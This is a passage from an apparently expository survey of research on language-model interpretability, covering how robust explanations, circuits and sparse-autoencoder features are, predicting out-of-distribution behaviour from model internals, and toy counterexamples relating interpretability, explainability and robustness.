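Explainability also depends on whether a person can understand the explanation, which the consistency formula doesn't measure. A list of 10,000 conditions could match a model's behaviour exactly and still be useless to everyone who read it. When Pres and colleagues discuss scientific hypotheses, they add that an explanation must be simpler than the system it explains, but a particular reader may still not understand the simpler account. Relying on human judges can also make the score less reliable. Pres and colleagues warn that a persuasive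 rationale may win over people who are judging whether a description fits, and they accept that consistency alone doesn't guarantee transparency or honesty.

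## Must a good explanation itself be robust?

An explanation of how a model works is more useful if it still holds when someone rewords the prompt, picks different examples or changes a setting in the analysis software. It can be more or less robust than the model itself. The gas company's model misses calm emails about leaks, but the explanation "it looks for two exclamation marks in a row" is right for every email, so the explanation is more robust than the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) shows the reverse. Its image classifier gives exactly the same probability of "T-shirt" before and after someone shifts the picture, but a popular method for scoring pixels explains the two predictions differently.

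Some researchers use "robust explanation" in another sense. Yeo and colleagues paraphrased Llama 2 70B's written reasoning and checked whether the model still reached the same answer from the paraphrase. This tests how a model responds to its own explanation, and a model whose answers didn't depend on its written reasoning would pass.

### What an invariant model requires of its explanations

Suppose a model reads a repeating heartbeat trace and gives the same diagnosis wherever the recording starts. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that a faithful explanation must also treat the original and shifted traces alike, because the model does. An explanation that lists the most influential training examples, or the concepts present in the trace, should stay the same. If the explanation scores each moment of the recording, the scores should shift along with the heartbeat.

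They measure both requirements. Let e(x) be the explanation for input x, G the group of transformations, |G| the number of transformations in it, and s a measure of similarity. The invariance score is

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(g(x)), e(x)],

where the sum runs over every g in G. The equivariance score is

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(g(x)), g'(e(x))],

where g' moves the scores in the way that g moves the input. For explanations made of numbers, s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When the group is too large to check in full, they average over a random sample of it.

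One of their models rates film reviews from a bag of words, which records the words that occur but not their order. For example, if the words in the review "brilliant dull plot" have scores of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1, swapping the first two words can't change the model's rating.

| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | brilliant 0.8 | dull −0.5 | plot 0.1 |
| After the swap, scores move with the words | dull −0.5 | brilliant 0.8 | plot 0.1 |
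| After the swap, scores stay put | dull 0.8 | brilliant −0.5 | plot 0.1 |

The scores should now be (−0.5, 0.8, 0.1). A method whose scores move with the words gives exactly that, for a similarity of 1. A method whose scores stay put credits "dull" with making the review positive, and its similarity is

(0.8 × −0.5 + −0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.8² + 0.5² + 0.1²) = −0.79 / 0.90 ≈ −0.88.

The group also contains "do nothing", which always scores 1, so the method's equivariance score for this review is (1 − 0.88)/2, or about 0.06.

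Crabbé and van der Schaar also give a way to make any explanation invariant, which is to average it over the group:

e<sub>inv</sub>(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(g(x)).

Transforming x first only changes the order of the inputs in the sum, so the total stays the same. This averaging is intended for explanations that ought to be invariant, such as lists of concepts. Averaging the correct word scores position by position would give (0.15, 0.15, 0.1), which is invariant but no longer distinguishes "brilliant" from "dull". A method that gave the same explanation for every input would also get a perfect invariance score. Passing the test is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for an explanation of an invariant model to be faithful.

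The tests covered a range of methods on models for heartbeats, molecules, 3D shapes, reviews and images. Methods that score words or pixels often failed when they replaced deleted parts of the input with random values. Methods that find influential training examples from the model's loss, its measure of error, were always invariant. Methods that use the model's internal representations were invariant only when they used invariant layers. Averaging explanations over more of the symmetry group steadily raised the robustness scores, which reached 1 once the average covered the whole group.

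In image classifiers that were nearly, but not exactly, invariant under rotation and reflection, the pixel scores used as explanations lost much of their equivariance. During training, the predictions stayed almost invariant, but the gradients, which many scoring methods rely on, did not. A gradient measures how steeply the output changes, and a small change in a function can greatly alter its slope. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function never changes its value by more than 0.01, but can change its slope by as much as 10.

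### What carries over to language models

Language models are only approximately invariant to rewording. That last result therefore suggests that any method that scores the words of a prompt by gradients may give different scores for two paraphrases even when the answer barely changes.

The averaging method also loses its guarantee, because paraphrases don't form a group. The paraphrases of a paraphrase are a different set from the paraphrases of the original, so the average depends on which sentence the researcher starts with and which paraphrases they collect. Equivariance is hard even to define for word scores. If "I can smell gas in my kitchen" becomes "There's an odour of gas in the kitchen", nothing determines which word should get the score for "smell", or where the score for "can" should go. Explanations based on concepts or circuits avoid this problem, because a researcher can compare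 the same list of features or connections for both sentences.

For circuits, however, the original argument has a gap, because invariant outputs guarantee invariant explanations only when the explanation depends only on the outputs. Just as the two toy models computed XOR by different methods, a single model could use one method on some prompts and another on the rest without changing its answer. A circuit that stayed the same for all the prompts would then be wrong about some of them.

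### How circuits change with the method and the data

Much of the evidence on circuits comes from one task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages from other prompts, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name. Circuit researchers call this percentage the circuit's faithfulness, although it measures only how well the circuit reproduces the model's output.

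Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small, reasonable changes. Switching off connections instead of whole components raised the score, and using activations from a single other prompt instead of an average lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The score even depended on whether they averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the right name leads the wrong one by 10 on one prompt and 0.1 on another in the full model, and by 8 and 0.5 in the circuit. Dividing the totals gives 8.5/10.1, or 84 per cent, but averaging the two percentages, 80 and 500, gives 290 per cent.

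Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) later traced most of these extreme scores to prompts on which the full model has almost no preference, so the calculation divides by nearly zero. Those scores are weak evidence of the circuit's quality.

Miller and colleagues treat the choice of method as meaningful, because researchers answer different questions depending on how they switch parts off. Setting activations to zero also removes the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, so a circuit has to include that mechanism to score well. Replacing activations with averages from similar prompts leaves it intact. They confirmed the point on tiny models compiled from known programs, where three automatic methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly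 once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of replacement as the search. Explanations that differ by method may therefore all be right, provided the researcher states which question each one answers.

The choice of prompts is harder to defend. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of a poll. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, traced a circuit from each, and compared the circuits by overlap. The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or about 0.56.

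| What changed | Average overlap between circuits |
|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.561 |
| New prompts from a similar source | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

These are averages over three small models and up to three tasks. Which examples were sampled seems to have mattered more than how they were worded, although the paraphrase test left out one task, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Some of the variation came from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of connections in GPT-2 exactly, it still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its average. The fast approximations that most researchers use often pushed the standard deviation above the average.

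Analysis settings could matter even more. On a task where Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had to complete a range of years, changing two settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the reference was 0.086 (3 shared connections out of 35). Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly the better explanation. On the Mary and John task, one overlap was 0.071, but every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so these circuits explained little.

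Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. Better methods should help researchers reach that threshold. Wu and colleagues' new way of scoring connections produced circuits that were at least as consistent across samples as the standard method's, and often more consistent.

### How features change

Features from sparse autoencoders are also sensitive to small edits. For *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. In models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, only 66 to 73 per cent of the most active features stayed the same on average. Among the features the team tracked individually, the edits never switched off the strongest or switched on the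 weakest, which suggests that most of the changes were in features between these extremes.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) identifies one likely cause, in autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of active features. A feature that ranked 128th on a sentence about someone's "favorite color" ranked 205th when the phrase became "most cherished color", and fell below the cutoff. A feature can disappear this way because others overtake it, even if its own strength is unchanged.

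Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also change the features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the subspaces the features span reappear, but individual features often don't. For instance, one run might find a feature for speech and another for music, while a second run finds their sum and difference, which span the same two-dimensional space. Stable features also had better labels, and were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect label score. Labels for unstable features tended to mention letter patterns or punctuation. A language model that saw only the labels could tell stable features from unstable ones 88 per cent of the time.

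Unstable features may still help to reconstruct the activations, so they aren't necessarily meaningless, but a researcher should hesitate before claiming that one is a concept the model uses. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes stability easier to check by showing that six statistics from one training run, which take little compute, predict which features would reappear in another. The best predictor is how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is.

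### An unreliable explanation or a different mechanism?

A good explanation of a model should not depend on an autoencoder's random initialization or on which of two equally suitable samples a researcher drew, because neither affects how the model works. Paraphrasing a prompt, however, changes the input the model processes. If the circuit changes too, the tracing may be unreliable, or it may correctly show that the model processed the two wordings differently.

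Li and colleagues' results mostly suggest that the explanations are unreliable. When they searched for the single-token change that would disturb the features most, the overlap fell to roughly 20 to 30 per cent. They also trained probes on the models' activations to detect something broad about each text, such as whether a headline concerned business. After the edits, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The activations still encoded the broad idea, even though the autoencoders' features had largely changed. But each probe tested for only one broad idea, and other information in the activations may have changed, so some of the new features may have been accurate.

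*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a real change of mechanism. The researchers traced GPT-2 small separately on each prompt. For example, "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and a version that begins "Kelly and Jack" have the same answer, "Kelly", so swapping the names preserves the meaning. But the circuits fell into two distinct groups according to the order of the names. Both groups use the same attention head to copy the answer to the output. When the correct name comes second, the head finds it through a signal that the researchers' software described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, that signal would point to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

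The signals came from an analysis of what made the head attend where it did, but a language model wrote their descriptions. Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. The kind of change that matters also depends on the model. In Pythia 160M, another small model, the circuits grouped by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

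Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different tracing method. They traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matched verbs to their subjects. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap inside each group and almost none between them. This seems to conflict with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, possibly because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts.

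Wu and colleagues infer that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because people can word it in endless ways. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones. The inference may be too pessimistic, since endless wordings could fall into a few groups, as the two orders of names did. Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. That would be useful for steering a model, but it would make every task's circuit stable by definition.

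### What averaging hides

Most tracing methods calculate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the results and keep the connections with the highest averages as the circuit. Suppose a model relies entirely on connection A for half the prompts and entirely on B for the other half. Both average 0.5, which wrongly suggests that each matters somewhat on every prompt. If the model uses B on only one prompt in 20, B's average is 0.05 and the method may drop it. More prompts make the averages more precise, so the circuit changes less when the prompts are resampled, but it doesn't describe what the model does on a particular prompt any more accurately.

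In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show that this can happen without lowering the score, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. They traced Llama 3.1 8B on addition, on questions about which object is in which box, and on an equal mixture of the two.

| Prompts used to trace the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
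|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. But 15 per cent of its connections appear only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the box circuit, so it is largely two mechanisms combined. Anyone who saw only the bottom row could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

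The same team then looked for the problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that differed in grammar, complexity or subject matter, traced a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did both circuits work on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 on retrieving the eighth. Some variants differed in more than wording, since a story with three people is harder than one with two, so these figures don't measure the effect of paraphrase alone.

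### Evidence that would tell the two cases apart

To judge how much rewording a prompt changes a circuit, we first need to know how much circuits differ when the wording stays the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures this for models that rate pieces of text. Circuits traced from two halves of the same set of prompts overlapped by 65 to 80 per cent, so paraphrased prompts shouldn't be expected to give a higher overlap. Randomly chosen connections overlapped by 0.7 to 5 per cent, and circuits for different judging tasks by 24 to 49 per cent. Renaming the labels in the prompt, such as the heading above the text to be rated, lowered the overlap by 10 to 25 points more than rewording the instructions alone. In the worst case, the overlap fell to about the level of two different tasks, which noise of the usual size wouldn't explain. The circuits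 still shared over 45 per cent of their components in every case, so the model was partly connecting the same parts differently.

Low overlap between the circuits found for two wordings doesn't by itself show that the model changed its mechanism, because two different circuits may both reproduce the model's behaviour. The researcher can test each circuit on the other wording. If both circuits work on both wordings, they are probably two descriptions that the evidence can't distinguish, and the researcher has no reason to think the mechanism changed. If each works only on its own wording, a change of mechanism is more likely. If only one works on both, the result is ambiguous, because that circuit may contain the other mechanism or merely share parts with it.

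Interventions can test the difference more directly. If GPT-2 uses the "second item" signal only when the right name comes second, removing the signal should make those answers worse without affecting the others. If both kinds of answer get equally worse, the two cases differ less than they appeared to in the two traces.

Researchers can also look for what the circuits have in common. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that circuits for paraphrases of a single Mary and John prompt, limited to 500 connections each, had 66 connections in common. That suggests a shared core, although some of those connections might appear in a circuit for any prompt. Comparing them with circuits for an unrelated task would show how many do.

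Rai and colleagues group prompts on which similar connections matter before averaging, so that averaging doesn't hide a second mechanism. The software isn't told which variant each prompt came from. It separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. For the remaining pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so for now the method can find only stark differences in mechanism.

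## Can a model's internals show whether its behaviour is robust?

One of the main reasons to trace a model's mechanisms is to predict how it will behave on untested inputs. If such predictions work, interpretability can supply evidence of robustness that ordinary testing can't, because a test covers only the inputs the tester chose, and a sound method and a shortcut may give the same answers on all of them.

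Suppose a programmer wants a model to check whether the brackets in a string nest properly, so that no bracket closes before one has opened. The model could take a shortcut and accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

| String | Properly nested? | Equal numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| (()()) | yes | yes |
| (((()) | no | no |
|)(() | no | yes |

Both methods would get full marks on a test made up of strings like the first two. They differ on the last string, but someone testing a language model on a realistic task may not know which input would reveal such a difference.

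Internal evidence may not show whether a model's behaviour is robust, because it can fit two accounts equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model whose internals might track gender directly or track professions as a proxy for it. Both interpretations are reproducible, but they predict different behaviour on unfamiliar data, and only testing those predictions can show which interpretation to act on.

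### Predicting which rule a model has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 tiny transformers to see whether the models' internals reveal which rule they had learned. The models were trained on bracket strings for which counting the brackets and checking their nesting always gave the same answer, and all of them reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as a model that only counted brackets would, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them.

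The team looked for attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to draw on, that distinguished one kind of position in familiar strings: those where the string up to that point had more closing brackets than opening ones. A model that only counts brackets has no obvious use for this distinction. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. Only 68 per cent of the models that did so had such a head, so its absence was weaker evidence that a model would fail to reject them.

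The next table compares this rule with two alternatives. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information used | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
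| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A model's depth, width and one other training setting usually predicted its rule better than its internals did. The internals were more useful when the predictor had never seen the models' combination of settings. General statistics unrelated to nesting, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, did at least as well as the nesting heads. However, using these statistics required a classifier trained on models whose behaviour on the unfamiliar strings was already known, whereas the idea of looking for nesting heads came from thinking about the task.

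Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly, to test whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted. Accuracy on the badly nested strings fell in models where a head consistently picked out the bad positions, but rose in models where the head's preference depended on how the string ended. The rise suggests that heads of the second type were suppressing the rule they were associated with. But accuracy rose only when the researchers classified heads by what they did on the unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by what they did on the familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, forcing even attention tended to lower accuracy for both types.

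The same intervention cut accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A part that seems unnecessary in an ordinary ablation test may therefore matter a lot on unusual inputs.

Eighteen of the one-layer models also judged the unfamiliar, badly nested strings by their first bracket alone. They couldn't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misjudged half of the invalid strings in the ordinary test, which they passed. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, a correct account of how a model handles familiar inputs could still lead to wrong predictions about new ones.

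A second experiment used 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. A model that understands the structure should turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences followed the structural rule 76 per cent of the time. Judging from the published figures, about two thirds of all the models did so, so the head was only a modest clue. Removing the head changed behaviour by less than a percentage point.

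### Checking whether a known mechanism is running

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether individual answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct were correct. They reasoned that if the model gets familiar prompts right by using a certain mechanism, an answer it reaches without that mechanism is more likely to be wrong.

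Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an existing account of the mechanism. In the task about Mary and John, the model must determine whether the correct name comes first or second. Huang and colleagues searched the activations for a subspace that carries this position, so that copying its contents from one prompt to another changes the answer as the account predicts.

Suppose the model then sees a new prompt with Chinese names and answers with the second name. The researchers copy the position part of its activations into familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, including one about Anna and Ben. If the copied part clearly represents "second", the model should now answer "Ben", whatever it answered before. The score for the new prompt is

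number of familiar prompts that give the predicted answer / number of familiar prompts tried.

A score of 9 out of 10 suggests that the model worked out the position properly, while a low score makes its answer to the new prompt suspect. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, unlike an ordinary probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The study covered five tasks, each with two kinds of changed prompt. The table shows one of these changes per task and compares counterfactual simulation with the best result from the model's own confidence and from probes that did not use the mechanism. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one.

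| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name is not repeated? Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? Worked examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, with a false hint added as an option | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
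| Obeying an instruction not to identify Harry Potter passages, with longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average score across all ten by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its advantage was much less consistent on familiar prompts. On the price task, an ordinary probe scored 0.955 before the currency changed, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.627 afterwards. When the researchers rephrased the names task, a probe's score fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Methods for predicting robustness can therefore become unreliable when the prompts change, although the one based on a mechanism held up better.

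The cities task shows this most clearly. When the worked examples in the prompt were Vietnamese cities, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93 at predicting its mistakes. With cities from Suriname, the model's accuracy dropped to 72 per cent and the confidence score predicted mistakes less well, at 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

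Part of the gain came from training on activations that carried a variable from the mechanism. With Chinese names, for example, this raised an ordinary probe's score from 0.607 to 0.806. Testing whether the activations had the expected effect accounted for the rest of the improvement to 0.997. But some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer without reliably predicting whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them easily even when it goes wrong later.

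The method works only where researchers already have a reasonable account of the mechanism. For general multiple-choice questions, they know roughly how a model selects an option but not how it does the law or algebra in the question. On the unchanged questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, at 0.810 against 0.785. The method is also least needed for the tasks with the best-known mechanisms, because a short program could check the model's answer by finding the name that is not repeated or testing whether a price is within a range.

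### Directions that separate wording from meaning

Another possible signal is a part of the activations that changes with a prompt's meaning but not with its wording. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong looked for one in *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026), using 1,400 groups of 41 sentences. One group starts with "What is the official language of France?" and also contains paraphrases, such as "Which language holds official status in France?", questions that change one detail, such as asking for the currency, and questions on unrelated subjects.

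For each edited sentence, the researchers subtracted the original's activations at the final token from the edited version's. This gives a list of numbers, Δz, showing how far and in what direction the edit moved the activations. They averaged these movements over n edits to form a matrix,

S = (1/n) Σ Δz Δz<sup>T</sup>,

with one matrix, S<sub>same</sub>, for paraphrases and another, S<sub>diff</sub>, for changes of meaning. They then looked for directions v that satisfy

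S<sub>diff</sub> v = λ S<sub>same</sub> v.

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. For each solution, λ is the average squared movement along v when the meaning changes, divided by the average when only the wording changes. If the averages are 9 for changes of meaning and 1 for paraphrases, λ is 9 and the direction mostly tracks meaning. If they are 2 and 4, λ is 0.5 and the direction mostly tracks wording. The directions with the largest values of λ make up what the paper calls the invariant subspace.

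In the worked example from Llama 3, the largest values of λ generally rose with depth, even though Liu and Chu had found that the representations of paraphrases tend to move further apart from layer to layer. Both can be true because λ is a ratio, and differences in meaning may grow faster than differences in wording.

The researchers used ten paraphrases from each group to find the directions and kept ten for testing. Ten paraphrases can move the activations along at most ten independent directions, out of thousands. In every other direction, the denominator of the ratio would be zero, so the method adds a small constant to it. A direction can therefore get a high λ just because none of those ten paraphrases moved the activations along it, so the tests on new paraphrases are essential.

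In these tests, Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the invariant part of one sentence's activations with that of another and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In Llama 3 8B, the change was 0.040 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, 0.360 when it came from a related question with a different meaning, and 0.986 when it came from another group. The other eight models, with 4 to 16 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

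The results suggest that these directions affect the output and carry some of the meaning, but the small effect of paraphrases is partly due to the method. It selects directions along which paraphrases barely move the activations, so copying this part from a paraphrase changes them only slightly. A fairer comparison would also shift the activations by the same distance in other directions. When the researchers swapped everything outside the invariant subspace, paraphrases also changed the output, and in the model they plotted, the change was about as large as for sentences with different meanings. The part outside the subspace probably contains some of the meaning as well as the wording.

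The paper does not test whether the subspace predicts robustness. It assumes that language models are strongly robust to paraphrase, although benchmarks of prompt sensitivity have found many answers that change with the wording. Its practical application is identifying which model produced a set of activations. To show a link with robustness, researchers would have to check across prompts whether the model's answers change more often when a paraphrase disturbs the invariant part.

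### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that sets a test of this kind on much harder problems. Under the plan, entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. They have to build a system that decides whether the model's success is robust to that change. The models come from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for AI systems.

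To label the cases, mathematicians write a short program that calculates the answer from the quantities in the problem, such as the sides of a triangle. The organisers can then change the quantities, calculate the new answers and test the model on the variants. They can also rename the variables, add irrelevant facts, introduce typos or move the same mathematics to a different setting. In the published examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100 to 60 per cent after a rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60 to 30 per cent after typos were added. The organisers chose these examples to show that such changes can lower accuracy, so the examples don't indicate how often strong models fail. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

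Some variants remove a premise so that the problem no longer has a solution. A robust model's response should then change to indicate that no solution exists. Qwen3.5's score fell from 100 to 10 per cent on one of these variants, which is a failure to respond to a meaningful change rather than oversensitivity to wording.

The label is "not robust" only if the model fails on most of the variants, which is a much looser standard than a worst-case one. A model that failed on 40 per cent of them would count as robust, although the organisers plan to leave out cases that aren't clear-cut.

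Before the competition opened, the organisers tried two simple systems on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. A probe of the activations at the last input token reached 58.4 per cent accuracy, plus or minus 7.5 points. A classifier that used the model's uncertainty while it wrote out its reasoning reached 69.2 per cent, plus or minus 10.1 points. The probe's range extends almost down to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the two ranges overlap, so these results show little more than that the uncertainty measure probably contains some signal. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 December, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

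Even a high winning score might not demonstrate interpretability, because the rules let entrants use token probabilities and any other statistics about the model's behaviour, as well as its weights and activations. An entrant could find that long, low-confidence solutions tend to be fragile without learning anything about how the model reached them.

An entry could also learn which models are generally fragile. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, described an early version with two models, a "robust" one that had passed every check and a "spurious" one that had relied on at least one misleading pattern. An entry that recognised the model might have done well without examining the solution. The later plan includes at least eight models, which makes this harder, but every type of model in the hidden test also appears in the public data.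 In the bracket experiment, how a model was trained predicted its rule better than its attention did. A comparable baseline here would use only the model's name, the type of change and the difficulty of the problem. An entry would have to beat that baseline to show that examining the internals improves the prediction.

The planned test set has about 240 cases. If they were independent, an accuracy of 70 per cent would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 points. But the cases come from only 30 problems, so the real margin is probably wider, and small differences between the leading entries won't mean much.

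### When does prediction count as understanding?

Li and colleagues defend prediction as a goal in its own right. Their view, which philosophers of science call instrumentalism, is that a concept is useful if it helps people predict what they will observe, whether or not it names a real cause. They point out that geneticists often learn from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. By the same reasoning, a pattern of attention that reliably predicted failure would be useful even if the model didn't use it.

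That is a good argument for building such warnings, but they don't explain the mechanism. A classifier trained on activations can be accurate without helping its users understand the model any better, just as a barometer helps people predict storms without showing them how storms form.

Suppose the gas company had a signal that flagged 5 per cent of the model's labels as unreliable. Staff could check those emails by hand, but they wouldn't know what the model was getting wrong. If they knew its exclamation-mark rule, they could predict its mistakes even on kinds of report they had never received. A learned signal may also stop working under new conditions, as the ordinary probes did when the currency symbol or the wording changed.

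The nesting heads are an intermediate case. They suggest which rule a model follows, and so predict which strings it will get wrong, but they don't show how it applies the rule.

One way to measure how much understanding a mechanism helps prediction is to compare two predictors on changes that neither has seen. Both have the same access to the activations, but only one uses an account of the mechanism. By that test, the account helped considerably in most of the settings that Huang and colleagues tried. It didn't help in the bracket experiment, where the predictor using general attention statistics scored 0.75 and the one using the nesting heads scored 0.73.

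## Does one property guarantee another, or come at its expense?

None of the three properties guarantees another, which can be proved using a few models small enough to write down. For example, an account of a model's mechanism can help someone predict where its behaviour will fail, but a model with a readable mechanism doesn't necessarily fail less often. Experiments are needed to find out whether the properties tend to go together in trained language models, and the results so far are mixed.

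### Four small models

A program that answers "yes" to every question gives the same output however its input changes. Anyone can understand its mechanism and describe its behaviour in a sentence. But if half the correct answers are "no", it is wrong half the time, so it isn't robust.

The gas company could replace its model with a list of word weights: 3 for "leak", 2 for "smell", 2 for "gas", −3 for "invoice" and 0 for every other word. The model marks an email as urgent if its word weights add up to at least 4, and as routine otherwise. "I can smell gas" scores 4 and is marked urgent, but "I can smel gas" scores 2 and is marked routine. A new employee could read the whole list in seconds and explain any decision faithfully, yet one typo makes the model miss a leak.

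Suppose a sealed device accepts two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and displays the larger. Testers tried all 10,000 pairs, and the rule "it shows the larger number" held every time. The device is robust over those inputs, and the rule explains its behaviour, but nobody knows whether it subtracts one number from the other, compares their digits or looks up the answer in a stored table.

Finally, a model can be interpretable and robust without being explainable as a whole. Suppose a lender's model takes twelve yes-or-no answers and has a separate part for each of the 4,096 possible combinations. The lender tossed a coin for each part to decide whether it approves or rejects the loan. Researchers could trace this circuit completely and predict the effect of disabling any part. But there are 2<sup>4096</sup> possible tables of decisions and far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one table in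 a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits over listing every entry. No layperson could use an account of the model's overall behaviour. An applicant can learn that a different answer to question 7 would have changed the decision, but can infer little from that about anyone else's application. If the lender treats the table as its official policy, the model's decisions are always correct, however the applicant formats the form.

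These examples refute all six possible guarantees, although each claim holds under an extra condition.

| Claim | Counterexample | The claim holds if |
|---|---|---|
| A robust model is interpretable | Sealed device | People can also examine its parts and follow what they do |
| A robust model is explainable | Coin-toss lender | Listeners know the right answers, so "it gets them right" tells them enough |
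| An interpretable model is robust | Word weights | Someone uses the understanding to find and repair the faults |
| An explainable model is robust | Word weights | The explanation covers the changed inputs and shows that the answers stay correct |
| An interpretable model is explainable | Coin-toss lender | The mechanism is short and uses ideas the listener has |
| An explainable model is interpretable | Sealed device | The explanation faithfully describes the mechanism |

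Invariance needs two conditions before it gives robustness. Write y(x) for the correct answer to x. If the model is right about the original, so that f(x) = y(x), and the change g leaves the correct answer alone, so that y(g(x)) = y(x), then an invariant model satisfies

f(g(x)) = f(x) = y(x) = y(g(x)),

and is right about the changed input too. The program that always answers "yes" fails the first condition on half its questions.

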